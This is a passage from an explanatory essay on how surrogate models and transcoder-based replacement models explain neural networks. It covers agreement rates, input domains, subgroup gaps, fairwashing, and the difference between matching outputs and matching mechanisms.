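"Informative" is also a low standard. A tree with 30 levels of questions can have over a billion leaves, and the proof for trees of limited depth rules nothing out until the sample is larger than that. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, though they accept that uninformative explanations can help people explore data or find faults in a program. They are concerned with high-risk decisions, where people draw conclusions about other cases, and they recommend supplying further information, such as how complex the model is. A bank could tell applicants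 that its model is a tree with at most five levels, but it may have no comparable limit to give for a large neural network.

### Rudin's argument against 90 percent

Rudin's objection to surrogates with 90 percent agreement has three steps:

1. An explanation that is right 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time.
2. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust the explanations.
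3. If people can't trust the explanations, they can't trust the network either.

Rudin also argues that some error is inevitable, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and nobody would then need the original. Rao's complexity gap theorem supports her claim only when the surrogate is simpler than the shortest program that reproduces the network's decisions. If those decisions follow a simple pattern that the network's weights obscure, an exact explanation is possible. Rudin would count such a network as interpretable and tell the bank to use the simple version.

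The arithmetic in step 1 is correct, but the 10 percent covers only the inputs on which the outputs differ. A surrogate can also match the network's output for the wrong reason, as Rudin shows with an example about predicting re-arrest. The share of wrong explanations may therefore be higher than 10 percent, which strengthens her case.

Step 2 is easier to dispute. Rudin bases it on the claim that we can't know for certain whether a given explanation is correct. But the bank can know whether an explanation gives the right output, because it can run both the surrogate and the network on the applicant and compare. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 applicants, the bank can withhold those 100 explanations, and the other 900 will all lead to the right output. Burger likewise recommends measuring the surrogate's error on the input being explained, as well as its average error.

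But the 100 applicants still need an explanation, and theirs may well be the unusual cases in which people most want one. The bank also still has to test the precision of each path for the other 900.

Another reply to step 2 is that science relies on models that are partly false. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) uses the ideal gas law as an example. The law assumes that gas particles don't interact, which is untrue, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Leaving them out makes it clearer what does matter. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. On this view, being wrong on some inputs is not enough to make a surrogate untrustworthy.

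Sullivan doesn't think every distortion is acceptable, however. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution which, to save computation, assumed that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres. Deposits from farms travelled much further in the model, so it overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed the assumption. Unlike the gas law, which distorts only things that make no difference to the result, the Dutch model distorted something that mattered. Sullivan finds that the leading methods for ranking features, and for finding changes that would reverse a decision, often fail in the same way.

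A tree that matches the loan network on 90 percent of inputs can still fail this test. If the tree ignores age, and age almost never affects the network's decisions, the omission is like the one in the gas law. But if the tree ignores past bankruptcy, and the network refuses some people because of it, the omission misleads those people, however few they are. Physicists also know that the gas law fails at high pressure and have other equations for those conditions, whereas the bank can't work out where its tree fails from the agreement rate alone.

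*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin more directly. It argues that interpretable models are simplifications too, and that an explanation that agrees imperfectly with its model still has scientific value if it is "properly bounded and validated". This overlooks Sullivan's distinction between simplifying the world and simplifying another model. If the bank used the three-line tree to make its decisions, the tree might be wrong about who will repay, but it would explain exactly why the bank refused somebody. A surrogate for a network can be wrong about both. The paper also concedes much of Rudin's point by requiring explanations to be bounded and validated, because a figure of 90 percent alone neither bounds nor validates the explanation of an individual case.

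Step 3 is the weakest because the agreement rate depends on the surrogate as well as the network. If the bank replaced its tree with a much worse one, agreement might fall from 90 to 60 percent even though the network's decisions stayed the same. The bank can test the network's accuracy against actual repayments without using a surrogate.

The step is more convincing when the explanation was the main reason to trust the network. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't fully check its refusals against outcomes. It may rely on a surrogate to confirm that the network refuses people for sensible reasons. If the surrogate turns out to be unreliable, the bank has less evidence that the network is good, even though it hasn't found a fault in the network itself.

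Rudin has a better argument for her conclusion, and it doesn't depend on the 90 percent figure. She maintains that when data consist of meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. If a three-line tree predicts repayment as well as the network does, the bank can use the tree and doesn't need a surrogate. If the tree is less accurate, the bank has to decide how much the difference matters. For Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease records, replacing the network with its tree would have lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

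### Rare inputs

The bank can't run both models on inputs that nobody has seen yet, so for those it has to rely on the agreement rate. Even a very high rate doesn't guarantee that the models agree on a particular rare input. A rate of 99.99 percent allows a mismatch on one input in 10,000. If 100 inputs each have a probability of one in a million, the tree could disagree with the network on all of them and the rate could still be 99.99 percent.

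Suppose the network approves anyone who asks for exactly €7,413, whatever their savings, and one applicant in a million asks for that amount. The three-line tree doesn't use the loan amount, so it doesn't reveal this rule. If the tree matched the network on all 30,000 applications in a random test, we could claim with 95 percent confidence that they agree on at least 99.99 percent of applications. But there is only about a 3 percent chance that the test would include anyone who asked for €7,413.

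To guarantee a match on a one-in-a-million input from the overall rate alone, the bank would need an agreement rate above 99.9999 percent. Supporting that claim with random applications takes about three million matches in a row. If the bank already suspects the loan amount, it can instead run both models on a few dozen made-up applications for €7,413 with low savings. The network would approve them all and the tree would refuse any that failed its other conditions, so the first refusal would reveal the problem.

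## Choosing the domain of inputs

The rule about €7,413 barely affects the tree's agreement rate because so few applicants ask for that amount. If the bank tested the tree only on applications for €7,413, the rate could be far lower, even though neither model had changed. Agreement rates and precisions are averages over a domain, so they change with the domain.

The network with two yes-or-no features shows how large the effect can be. It refuses only applicants who have another loan (x1 = 1) and no guarantor (x2 = 0). The table gives the precision of "has another loan" as an explanation of an approval and the agreement rate of a surrogate that approves everyone. In the last three rows, half of applicants have another loan and 90 percent have a guarantor.

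| Domain | Precision of x1 = 1 | Agreement rate of "approve everyone" |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally likely | 50% | 75% |
| Real shares, with no link between the features | 90% | 95% |
| Real shares, and everyone without a guarantor has another loan | 80% | 90% |
| Real shares, and nobody without a guarantor has another loan | 100% | 100% |

A bank that requires 90 percent precision would accept the explanation in two of these domains and reject it in the other two. The bank can't decide from the frequency of each feature alone, because the last three rows differ only in how the features occur together.

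### Six common domains

| Domain | What the claim covers | Impossible inputs it counts |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | Every input the network could receive | All of them, each with the same weight as a real applicant |
| Features drawn independently | Inputs with a realistic share of each value | Combinations of values that can't occur together |
| The real population, with its correlations | People like those who actually apply | None, if the bank can sample from it |
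| A fixed data set | The recorded cases only | None, apart from recording errors |
| A neighbourhood of one case | Altered copies of that case | Copies whose changed values don't fit the rest |
| A small ball checked by a verifier | Every point within a stated distance of the case | All those within that distance, though they can only make the claim harder to prove |

When all combinations are equally likely, impossible inputs can far outnumber possible ones. Networks often receive a category such as occupation as a group of yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which should be "yes". Ten occupations need ten columns, and only ten of the 1,024 combinations are possible. More than 99 percent of the inputs would describe somebody with no occupation or several. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* uses income data in which nine features become 33 columns in this way. The analyst can avoid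 this particular problem by drawing one occupation for each input instead of drawing the ten columns separately.

Drawing each feature independently, even at its real frequency, can produce patients who can't exist. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives the example that men cannot be pregnant. If half the patients in a data set are men and 2 percent of all patients are pregnant, independent draws make 1 percent of the inputs pregnant men, which is half of all the pregnant inputs. The precision of a rule about pregnancy then depends as much on impossible patients as on possible ones.

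The Anchors program for tables has a milder version of this problem. It takes all the free features from one real record, so they keep their correlations with each other but not with the features in the rule. In the third row of the table above, the program would fix x1 = 1, take x2 from a random applicant, and find a guarantor 90 percent of the time. It would therefore report 90 percent precision for a rule whose true precision is 80 percent.

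Mixed inputs can also be unlike anything in the network's training data. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, point out that a method may then misjudge whether a set of features is sufficient. Explanations computed on unrealistic inputs can mislead people about real ones. Some methods set every free feature to one fixed value, such as the blank token that hides a word from a language model. This leaves only one completion to test, so the result is either 0 or 100 percent and depends entirely on the value chosen. Bassan and colleagues instead train the network to output a short sufficient reason with each prediction, and include mixed inputs in the training. Because their method requires training the network, it doesn't help a bank explain a network it already has.

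### Realistic completions

Drawing realistic completions requires a model of the data. The original Anchors method for images keeps the pieces in the anchor and covers the rest with another picture. In *GANchors*, David, Keane and Noh (2019) filled in the rest with a generative network, which produces new images similar to those it learned from. They compared the two methods on the same classifier of handwritten digits, using one test image of each digit, cut into 15 pieces. With realistic completions, the average anchor shrank from 4.2 pieces to between 1.6 and 1.9, and its precision rose from 98.2 percent to between 98.7 and 99.3 percent. The fastest version took more than a minute and a half per explanation, compared with about five seconds for the original.

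The shorter anchors may not show which pixels the classifier relies on. If the anchor contains a curve found only in a 2, the generative network will complete nearly every image as a 2. An accurate classifier will then output "2" whichever pixels it uses. David and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the explanation. Ten test images are also too few to measure the improvement precisely.

Strict sufficient reasons have the same weakness when the domain contains only possible inputs. Suppose a model's output depends only on whether a patient is a woman. Being pregnant is then a sufficient reason for the output, even though the model does not use pregnancy. Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous and show that there can be a huge number of them. In one of their examples, a model uses a single feature, which is 1 exactly when about half or more of the other features are 1. If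 there are 33 features and all are 1, any 16 of the 32 irrelevant features form a sufficient reason, so there are about 601 million superfluous reasons and only one genuine reason.

One remedy is to discard a reason if another reason applies to all the same possible inputs and to others as well. "Woman" applies to every pregnant patient and to many other patients, so it replaces "pregnant". This makes explanations harder to compute, and it can't separate two features that always occur together.

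The right domain therefore depends on what the bank wants to know. To tell an applicant how the network treats similar people, the bank should use realistic completions, even if some of the facts in the explanation are only correlated with what the network uses. To find out which features the network uses, the bank has to break those correlations by testing some unrealistic inputs.

A fixed data set contains only real cases, and the percentage is exact for them. But each additional fixed feature leaves fewer matching cases. If each one excludes half of the remaining applicants, ten features leave about one out of 1,000, who is probably the applicant whose decision is being explained. A precision of 100 percent is then as uninformative as the perfect global value of an income that no other applicant shares. Cooper and Amgoud find that explanations are much easier to compute from a sample but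 may contradict each other. For example, a reason for approval and a reason for refusal can each hold throughout the sample and still both apply to a new applicant.

### Neighbourhoods and verified balls

A neighbourhood around one applicant's input suits questions about that applicant, but an input close to a real one can still be impossible. For example, if the analyst changes only one of the ten occupation columns, the applicant has either no occupation or two.

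The width of the neighbourhood also matters. Suppose a network approves everyone who earns at least €28,000, and the applicant earns €30,000. If the analyst varies her income evenly by up to €1,000 in either direction, the network approves every copy. It approves 75 percent if the limit is €4,000, and 60 percent if the limit is €10,000. A percentage for "similar applicants" has no clear meaning without the width, or the parameter that controls it, such as σ in the bound for linear surrogates.

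A verifier is a program that proves a statement about every point in a region instead of testing a sample. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses verifiers to look for sufficient reasons within a ball, which contains all inputs within a chosen distance of the case. A set of features is a sufficient reason if, with those features fixed, no point in the ball changes the network's output. In the income example, a verifier could prove that no change of up to €1,000 affects the output, but it would reject the same claim for €4,000. This method needs no percentage threshold, because one exception disproves the claim.

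Sampling can miss such an exception. If the output changes in only a thousandth of the ball, 1,000 random samples have a 37 percent chance of all missing it. Bassan and colleagues give an example from credit-risk data. Judging by the sampled points, fixing one feature seems to guarantee a positive output, but between those points another feature's contribution falls far enough to reverse the output.

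The smallest sufficient set is hard to find for neural networks in general, but easier for a neural additive model because it scores each feature with a separate small network and adds up the scores. Suppose an applicant's total is 3 points above the cut-off, and changes within the ball can lower the scores of four features by up to 4, 2, 1.5 and 0.5 points. If the analyst fixes only the first feature, the others can still lower the total by 4, which reverses the decision. If she fixes the first two, the others can lower it by at most 2, so these two features are a smallest sufficient set. Once the program has sorted the features by their largest possible drop, it can find how many to fix by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about six checks for 33 features.

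Impossible inputs are less of a problem for a verified claim than for a percentage. The ball may include an applicant with 2.3 children, but a claim proved for every point in the ball also holds for all the real applicants in it. If the proof fails, the only counterexamples may be impossible inputs. Impossible inputs can push a percentage up or down, and the reader can't tell which. The main limitation of a verified ball is its size. A proof about incomes within €1,000 of the applicant's doesn't cover someone who earns €5,000 less.

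### Replacement models for language models

For a language model, the domain is a collection of text, and the choice of text can affect the match rate as much as the quality of the surrogate does. The best-known match rate is the 50 percent that Ameisen and colleagues measured for their replacement model.

The original model has attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each word separately. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention layers and replaced the outputs of all 17 MLP layers with reconstructions from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature of the transcoder reads the model's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained the transcoder to keep the reconstruction error low while using few features at a time. Larger transcoders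 matched the original model more often, and the 50 percent figure comes from the largest, which has 10 million features.

Part of the mismatch arises because the transcoder runs on a new domain. It was trained on internal states from the original model, but in the replacement model it receives states that its own earlier reconstructions have already distorted, so errors can build up from layer to layer. As a rough illustration, if each of 17 layers independently preserved the top token 96 percent of the time, all 17 would preserve it only about 50 percent of the time.

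The figure also depends on the choice of prompts, which were limited to those the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Excluding confident predictions probably lowered the figure, since a small error rarely changes a prediction made with high confidence. Excluding wrong predictions may have raised it, because a model often has low confidence when it is wrong.

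To study a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model that adds back the reconstruction error at every layer and keeps the attention patterns fixed. It matches the original model exactly, but only because they built it to, and its domain is just that one prompt. They compare it to an approximation of a curve near one point, which becomes less accurate further away. They investigate separately whether the two models work in the same way, by perturbing the features.

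Goodfire's later *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a higher figure, "59% token accuracy", for a transcoder trained on GPT-2 Small, an older 12-layer model. It does not specify the test prompts, or whether a match means agreeing with the original model's top token or with the actual next word.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for four sizes of the model Qwen-3, with a separate transcoder for each layer. The surrogate's top token matched the model's on 98.7 percent of prompts for the smallest and largest models, and on 97.3 percent for the two in between. The prompts cover three steps in managing an assistant's memory, which are extracting facts from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from memory. Every prompt ends with the fixed opening of a structured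 answer. In the decision step, the instructions allow only four answers (add, update, delete or none), so matching is much easier than it is on open-ended text.

The rates are averages over the three steps, with 50 prompts for each, so they correspond to 148 and 146 matches out of 150. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 95.3 to 99.6 percent and 93.3 to 99.0 percent, overlap too much to rank even the four Qwen models. Elsewhere in the paper, Mao and colleagues use local replacement models with error corrections. In describing this test, they don't say whether it included the corrections, which would make near-perfect agreement unsurprising.

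We can't tell from the figures of 50, 59 and 98.7 percent which replacement model is best, or whether the methods have improved, because the original models, the prompts and possibly the definition of a match all differ. A fair comparison would test different replacements for the same original model on the same text, and report the match rate separately for confident and unconfident predictions.

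Other work from 2026 uses measures that are easy to mistake for agreement rates. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a "replacement score" of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. This score is the share of influence on the output that passes through the transcoder's features instead of its error terms, so 0.8 doesn't mean that the top token matches on 80 percent of prompts.

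*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for networks that classify images. In one test with 100 kinds of object, the original network's accuracy was 61.7 percent. Replacing its last five MLP layers left accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1 percent, while replacing all 12 lowered it to 51.1 percent. Replacing all 12 only for the token that summarises the image gave 61.7 percent again, but this does not establish high agreement, because the error rates alone would allow that version and the original to give the same answer on anywhere from 23 to 99.9 percent of images.

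An image generator has no top token to compare. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLP layers of the generator FLUX.1[schnell] and compares the modified model's pictures with the original's on 512 prompts. In the examples shown, the composition and the positions of objects survive, but textures and small objects change. Whether such a pair counts as a match depends on how much detail the user needs.

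The domain can also affect a comparison between two methods for the same model. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a layer's most active original units with transcoders on ordinary web text instead of a filtered set of prompts. With a trained correction, the original units could preserve the model's predictions better than the transcoders, but without it they did worse, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to preserve those predictions, using text from the same collection as the test. Some of the improvement may come from that, so a test on a different kind of text would be useful.

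### Subgroups as smaller domains

A group of applicants is a smaller domain, and its agreement rate can differ from the overall rate. Suppose a tree agrees with the network on 90 percent of 1,000 applicants, but on only 32 of the 80 who are under 25, or 40 percent. It then agrees on 868 of the other 920, or 94 percent. The young applicants are 8 percent of the total but account for 48 of the 100 mismatches. Reversing the tree's output for them would raise their agreement rate to 60 percent.

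*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* tests four surrogate methods on data about incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and re-arrests. Its summary of results gives 7 percentage points as the largest gap in agreement between groups, but its tables include much larger ones. On the income data, LIME's agreement with a neural network differed by 20.6 points between men and women. On the bar-exam data, LIME's lowest agreement for any racial group was 21.4 points below the average. Many other gaps were small, and none on the re-arrest data exceeded 2.4 points.

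The worst-served group can be the majority, so a bank that checks only minorities can miss it. On the income data, agreement for the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below the average. With two groups, this shortfall equals the gap between them multiplied by the other group's share of the data. The gap was 20.6 points, so the other group made up about a third of the data and the worse-served group about two thirds.

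Simpler surrogates can make the gaps larger. On the intensive-care data, LIME's gaps grew when it used fewer features. When the model was a neural network, giving extra weight to the cases that a first version got wrong reduced LIME's gaps on three of the four data sets. Balancing the groups before fitting a tree did not consistently reduce the gaps.

A surrogate can hide discrimination even if it agrees with the network equally often for each group. Suppose the network approves 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women. The surrogate tree reverses the network's decision for 10 percent of each group, refusing men the network approves and approving women the network refuses. It agrees with the network on 90 percent of each group but approves 60 percent of both, so the 20-point difference disappears. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* proves the general rule: the surrogate changes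 the difference in approval rates by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors, where an error is +1 if only the surrogate approves and −1 if only the network approves. A regulator looking for discrimination should therefore compare the network's own approval rates for the two groups.

Small groups also need separate samples. A random test of 300 applicants would include only about 24 from a group that makes up 8 percent. If the tree matched the network for 10 of the 24, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 24 to 61 percent. Sampling 300 people from the group would narrow the interval to about 11 points wide.

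### Changes after deployment

The domain can change after the bank has measured the agreement rate. If groups with low agreement become more common, the overall rate falls even though both models stay the same, as in the earlier example of the tree's second line. The bank can predict the fall if it knows the agreement rate for each group and can estimate the new mix of groups.

Testing a surrogate on past applicants provides no evidence about how often it matches the network on a new kind of applicant. Suppose a decision tree matches a bank's network on 90 percent of loan applications. The bank then starts lending to companies, which soon make up 10 percent of applications. If agreement on the remaining applications stays at 90 percent, the overall rate could be as low as 81 percent, if the tree matches the network for none of the companies, or as high as 91 percent, if it matches for all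 of them.

Some evidence suggests that surrogates often match a network less closely on new kinds of input. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) simplifies one component of a small language model at a time, such as a single attention head, and compares the result with the original. The simplified versions matched the originals better on inputs like those in training than on systematically different ones. The experiments covered a limited range of tasks, and the gaps could be larger when a surrogate replaces more of the model.

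A feature set can lose precision in the same way. In the two-feature example with independent features, "has another loan" has a precision of 90 percent because 90 percent of applicants have a guarantor. If that share falls to 60 percent, so does the precision. A verified ball is more robust because a proof about every point in it remains valid however common each point becomes, as long as the network doesn't change.

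The bank can monitor the agreement rate by running new applications through both models and counting the matches. If 300 new applications produced 234 matches, the interval would run from 73 to 82 percent, clearly indicating a fall from 90. But if agreement fell from 90 to 40 percent only within a group that makes up 8 percent of applicants, the overall rate would drop by just four points, which a sample of 300 would often miss. The bank should therefore monitor such groups separately.

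## Same outputs for different reasons

The bank can monitor how often its tree and its network give the same output, but this doesn't show whether they compute it the same way. Two accurate models must agree on most inputs however they work. Even a surrogate that matches the network on every input tested may use different features, or combine the same features in different steps.

### A rule about race that matches a model without it

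Rudin gives an example from criminal justice, where some courts use a model to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. Most of these models use age and criminal record but not race. But in the data she has worked with, age and record are both correlated with race. A surrogate could therefore reproduce many of the model's predictions with a rule that predicts re-arrest for Black people. A defendant who read the rule would wrongly conclude that the model had used his race.

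Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use widely. ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear formula captures a nonlinear effect of age imperfectly, and a feature correlated with age can then pick up part of the effect that the formula misses. Rudin doesn't claim to know what COMPAS does, since its formula is secret. She argues that the surrogate could not establish whether COMPAS depends on race, and she would rather call surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

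In a version with two features, the surrogate can match the network on most inputs while using a different feature. Suppose groups A and B have 500 people each, and 450 people in group A have a long record but only 50 in group B do. The network predicts re-arrest for everyone with a long record, regardless of group. The surrogate predicts re-arrest for everyone in group A, regardless of record. The two models agree on the 450 people in group A with a long record and the 450 in group B without one, or 90 percent overall. The right-hand column of the table gives the agreement rates if everyone in group A has a long record and nobody in group B does.

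| Inputs | Group and record usually go together | Group and record always go together |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 people as they are | 90% | 100% |
| The same people with only the group changed | 10% | 0% |
| The same people with only the record changed | 10% | 0% |
| People whose group and record are unrelated | 50% | 50% |

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses a case like the one in the right-hand column to prove that a surrogate can agree with a model everywhere in the domain and still mislead people. In the proof, two features always have the same value, and the model tests one while the surrogate tests the other.

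Claim (b) has the same weakness. Among the 1,000 people as they are, "belongs to group A" has a precision of 90 percent, although the network doesn't use group membership.

### Surrogates that make a biased model look fair

A surrogate can also leave out a feature that the model relies on. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) warn that a company could use such a surrogate to make an unfair model look fair. They measured unfairness as the difference in how often a model gives two groups the favourable output. On income data, their model had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. They found a surrogate that agreed with it on 90.8 percent of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. A separate auditing tool ranked sex second in importance for the original model and last for the surrogate. On re-arrest data, the gap between racial groups shrank from 17 points to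 8, but the surrogate agreed with the model on only 74.8 percent of people.

It was even easier to make explanations of single decisions look fair. The income data included 2,634 women who received the unfavourable output and whose closest neighbours had a gap of more than 5 points. For each of these women, there was a local surrogate that gave the same output as the model but had no gap among those neighbours.

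A high agreement rate limits how much of a gap between groups a surrogate can hide. If two groups are the same size, the surrogate's gap can differ from the model's by at most twice the disagreement rate. This limit is 18.4 points at 90.8 percent agreement, enough to hide the 13-point gap in the income data, and 2 points at 99 percent. The limit is looser when one group is small, because all the disagreements may fall within that group.

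But the limit applies only to the surrogate's outputs, not to the features it mentions, which are what people read. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this with law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The students had said beforehand that a model that predicts whether a defendant is risky should not use race or gender, but should use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. They showed each of 41 students either the model's own rules or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

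| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two relevant features | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the two relevant features | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations had almost the same agreement rate, so it can hardly explain the differences in trust. Each trust figure comes from only about ten students, but the difference between 9 and 88 percent is too large to explain by chance. The students were also misled despite a warning, which they understood, that the explanations described correlations and not causes.

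Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other participants explore different explanations, for instance by asking how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to measure the effect, but the result suggests people do better when they can ask about a particular feature than when they read one fixed explanation.

A misleading surrogate may be difficult to detect from outside. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) report that such surrogates also work on people who were not in the original data, and that a surrogate made for one model can be used for another. They propose measuring the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high agreement. If surrogates that match the bank's network on at least 90 percent of applicants have gaps ranging from 1 to 20 points, the gap in any one of them is little evidence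 about the network.

### Changing one thing at a time

A stronger test, which doesn't require looking inside the network, is to change one input feature and see whether the outputs of the surrogate and the network change in the same way. In the two-feature example, changing only a person's group always reverses the surrogate's output but never affects the network's.

If two models compute the same function in different steps, changing the input can't tell them apart. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting a list, which many different algorithms can do with the same result. A smaller example is XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. One program could calculate "a or b" and "a and b", and output 1 if only the first is true. Another could calculate "a and not b" and "b and not a", and output 1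 if either is true. Both programs give the same output for each of the four possible inputs.

Changing a step inside each program, which researchers call an intervention, can tell the two programs apart. If we force "a or b" to be false, the overlap program outputs 0 for every input. If we force "a without b" to be false, the one-sided program still outputs 1 when only b is 1. To intervene on a neural network, researchers must first propose which internal part corresponds to which step of a program.

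*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a replacement model's account of a computation is only a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the original model. In one case it cites, the replacement model pointed to a feature for Texas. When researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". Matching outputs could not have provided this evidence, because it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs.

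Researchers sometimes infer more than this from matching outputs. Mao and colleagues found no fact-extraction circuits in the smallest of their four language models. They ruled out a poor transcoder as the reason because the replacement model's top token nearly always matched the original's. A high match rate makes a poor transcoder less likely, but a transcoder can also produce the same token through a different computation, and then its circuits would be a poor guide to the model's.

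### Anthropic's replacement models

Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement models with interventions as well as by comparing outputs. One test examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to the replacement model, one pathway works out the last digit while another estimates the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the original model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the two-pathway account predicts, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise against reading too much into the exact digits.

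They also measured the match more systematically on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in turn and recorded how much the later features changed in the original model, then compared these changes with the influence that the replacement model assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.72. The replacement model was therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

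In a harder test, researchers made the same small internal change in the original model and in the local replacement model, which matches the original exactly on one prompt. The two models responded differently, even on that prompt. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the effects was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences grew with each layer. After several layers, the directions were still largely related, but the sizes of the effects in the replacement model could be badly wrong.

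Larger transcoders gave the same top token as the original model more often, but their responses to internal changes were, if anything, slightly less faithful. Choosing between transcoders by agreement rate alone could therefore mean picking the one whose mechanism is further from the model's.

Some of the successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose the replacement model indicates that feature A activates B, and B activates C. Ameisen and colleagues say their method of intervening on A almost guarantees the expected effect on B, so only the later effects, on C and the output, test the account. The researchers also usually changed several features at once, and chose the layer where the effect was largest.

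Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to shortening chains of steps, since each of their features can contribute directly to many later layers. In one prompt about capital cities, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into a single early layer. This makes the explanation easier to read, but if the original model uses the chain, the explanation misdescribes how the model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this error in a small artificial model whose mechanism the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced circuits of several steps with sums of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour. In a chain from A to B to C, for example, it might connect A directly to both B and C. Changing B would then affect C in the original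 model but not in the replacement.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the parts of a transcoder that correspond to something in the network. They found that some transcoder features closely match a single neuron in the network, both in what activates them and in what they contribute to the output. In 13 publicly available transcoders, these "neuron features" made up a large share of the activity in later layers, often around half. They also accounted for most of the transcoder's success in matching the original layer's response to very small changes.

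The neuron features were also much more stable when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders of the same size from a different random start. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 8,100 were neuron features, and 94 percent of those had a close match in the second run, compared with only about 9 percent of the rest. Many of the unstable features are still easy to interpret, so a feature can have a clear meaning even if another training run would not have produced it. Some of them detect particular two-word phrases, which individual neurons are nearly useless for detecting.

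### Many circuits for one behaviour

If different training runs produce different features, there may be no single explanation to find. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

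One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers searched it for circuits, parts of the network that give the right output when everything else is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logical steps such as "and" and "or", and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

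They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that might carry out their steps. They tested each candidate with interventions, copying an internal value from one input into the network's calculation for another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 mappings of an algorithm's steps onto the network that passed every check, including some for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on this intervention test doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses.

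Some of these numbers make the problem look larger than it is. Two circuits count as different if they differ by a single connection, so many of the 85 may be minor variants of each other. The two algorithms are not minor variants, because they describe different steps. Méloux and colleagues also could not single out one explanation by choosing the circuit with the fewest parts.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, perhaps because each task had less of the network available to it, but the effect levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

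These are toy networks, and language models may be different. Language models are too large to search exhaustively, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

### Explanations as answers to causal questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer and how often each kind matters. Some may ask what the network outputs for a given input. Others are causal, such as what it would output if a certain internal value were zero. The error of an explanation e is then

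L(e) = E_q [ D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e) ],

where E_q is the average over the questions and D measures how far apart two answers are. If every question asks for the output on an input from the domain, and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, L(e) is simply 1 minus the agreement rate.

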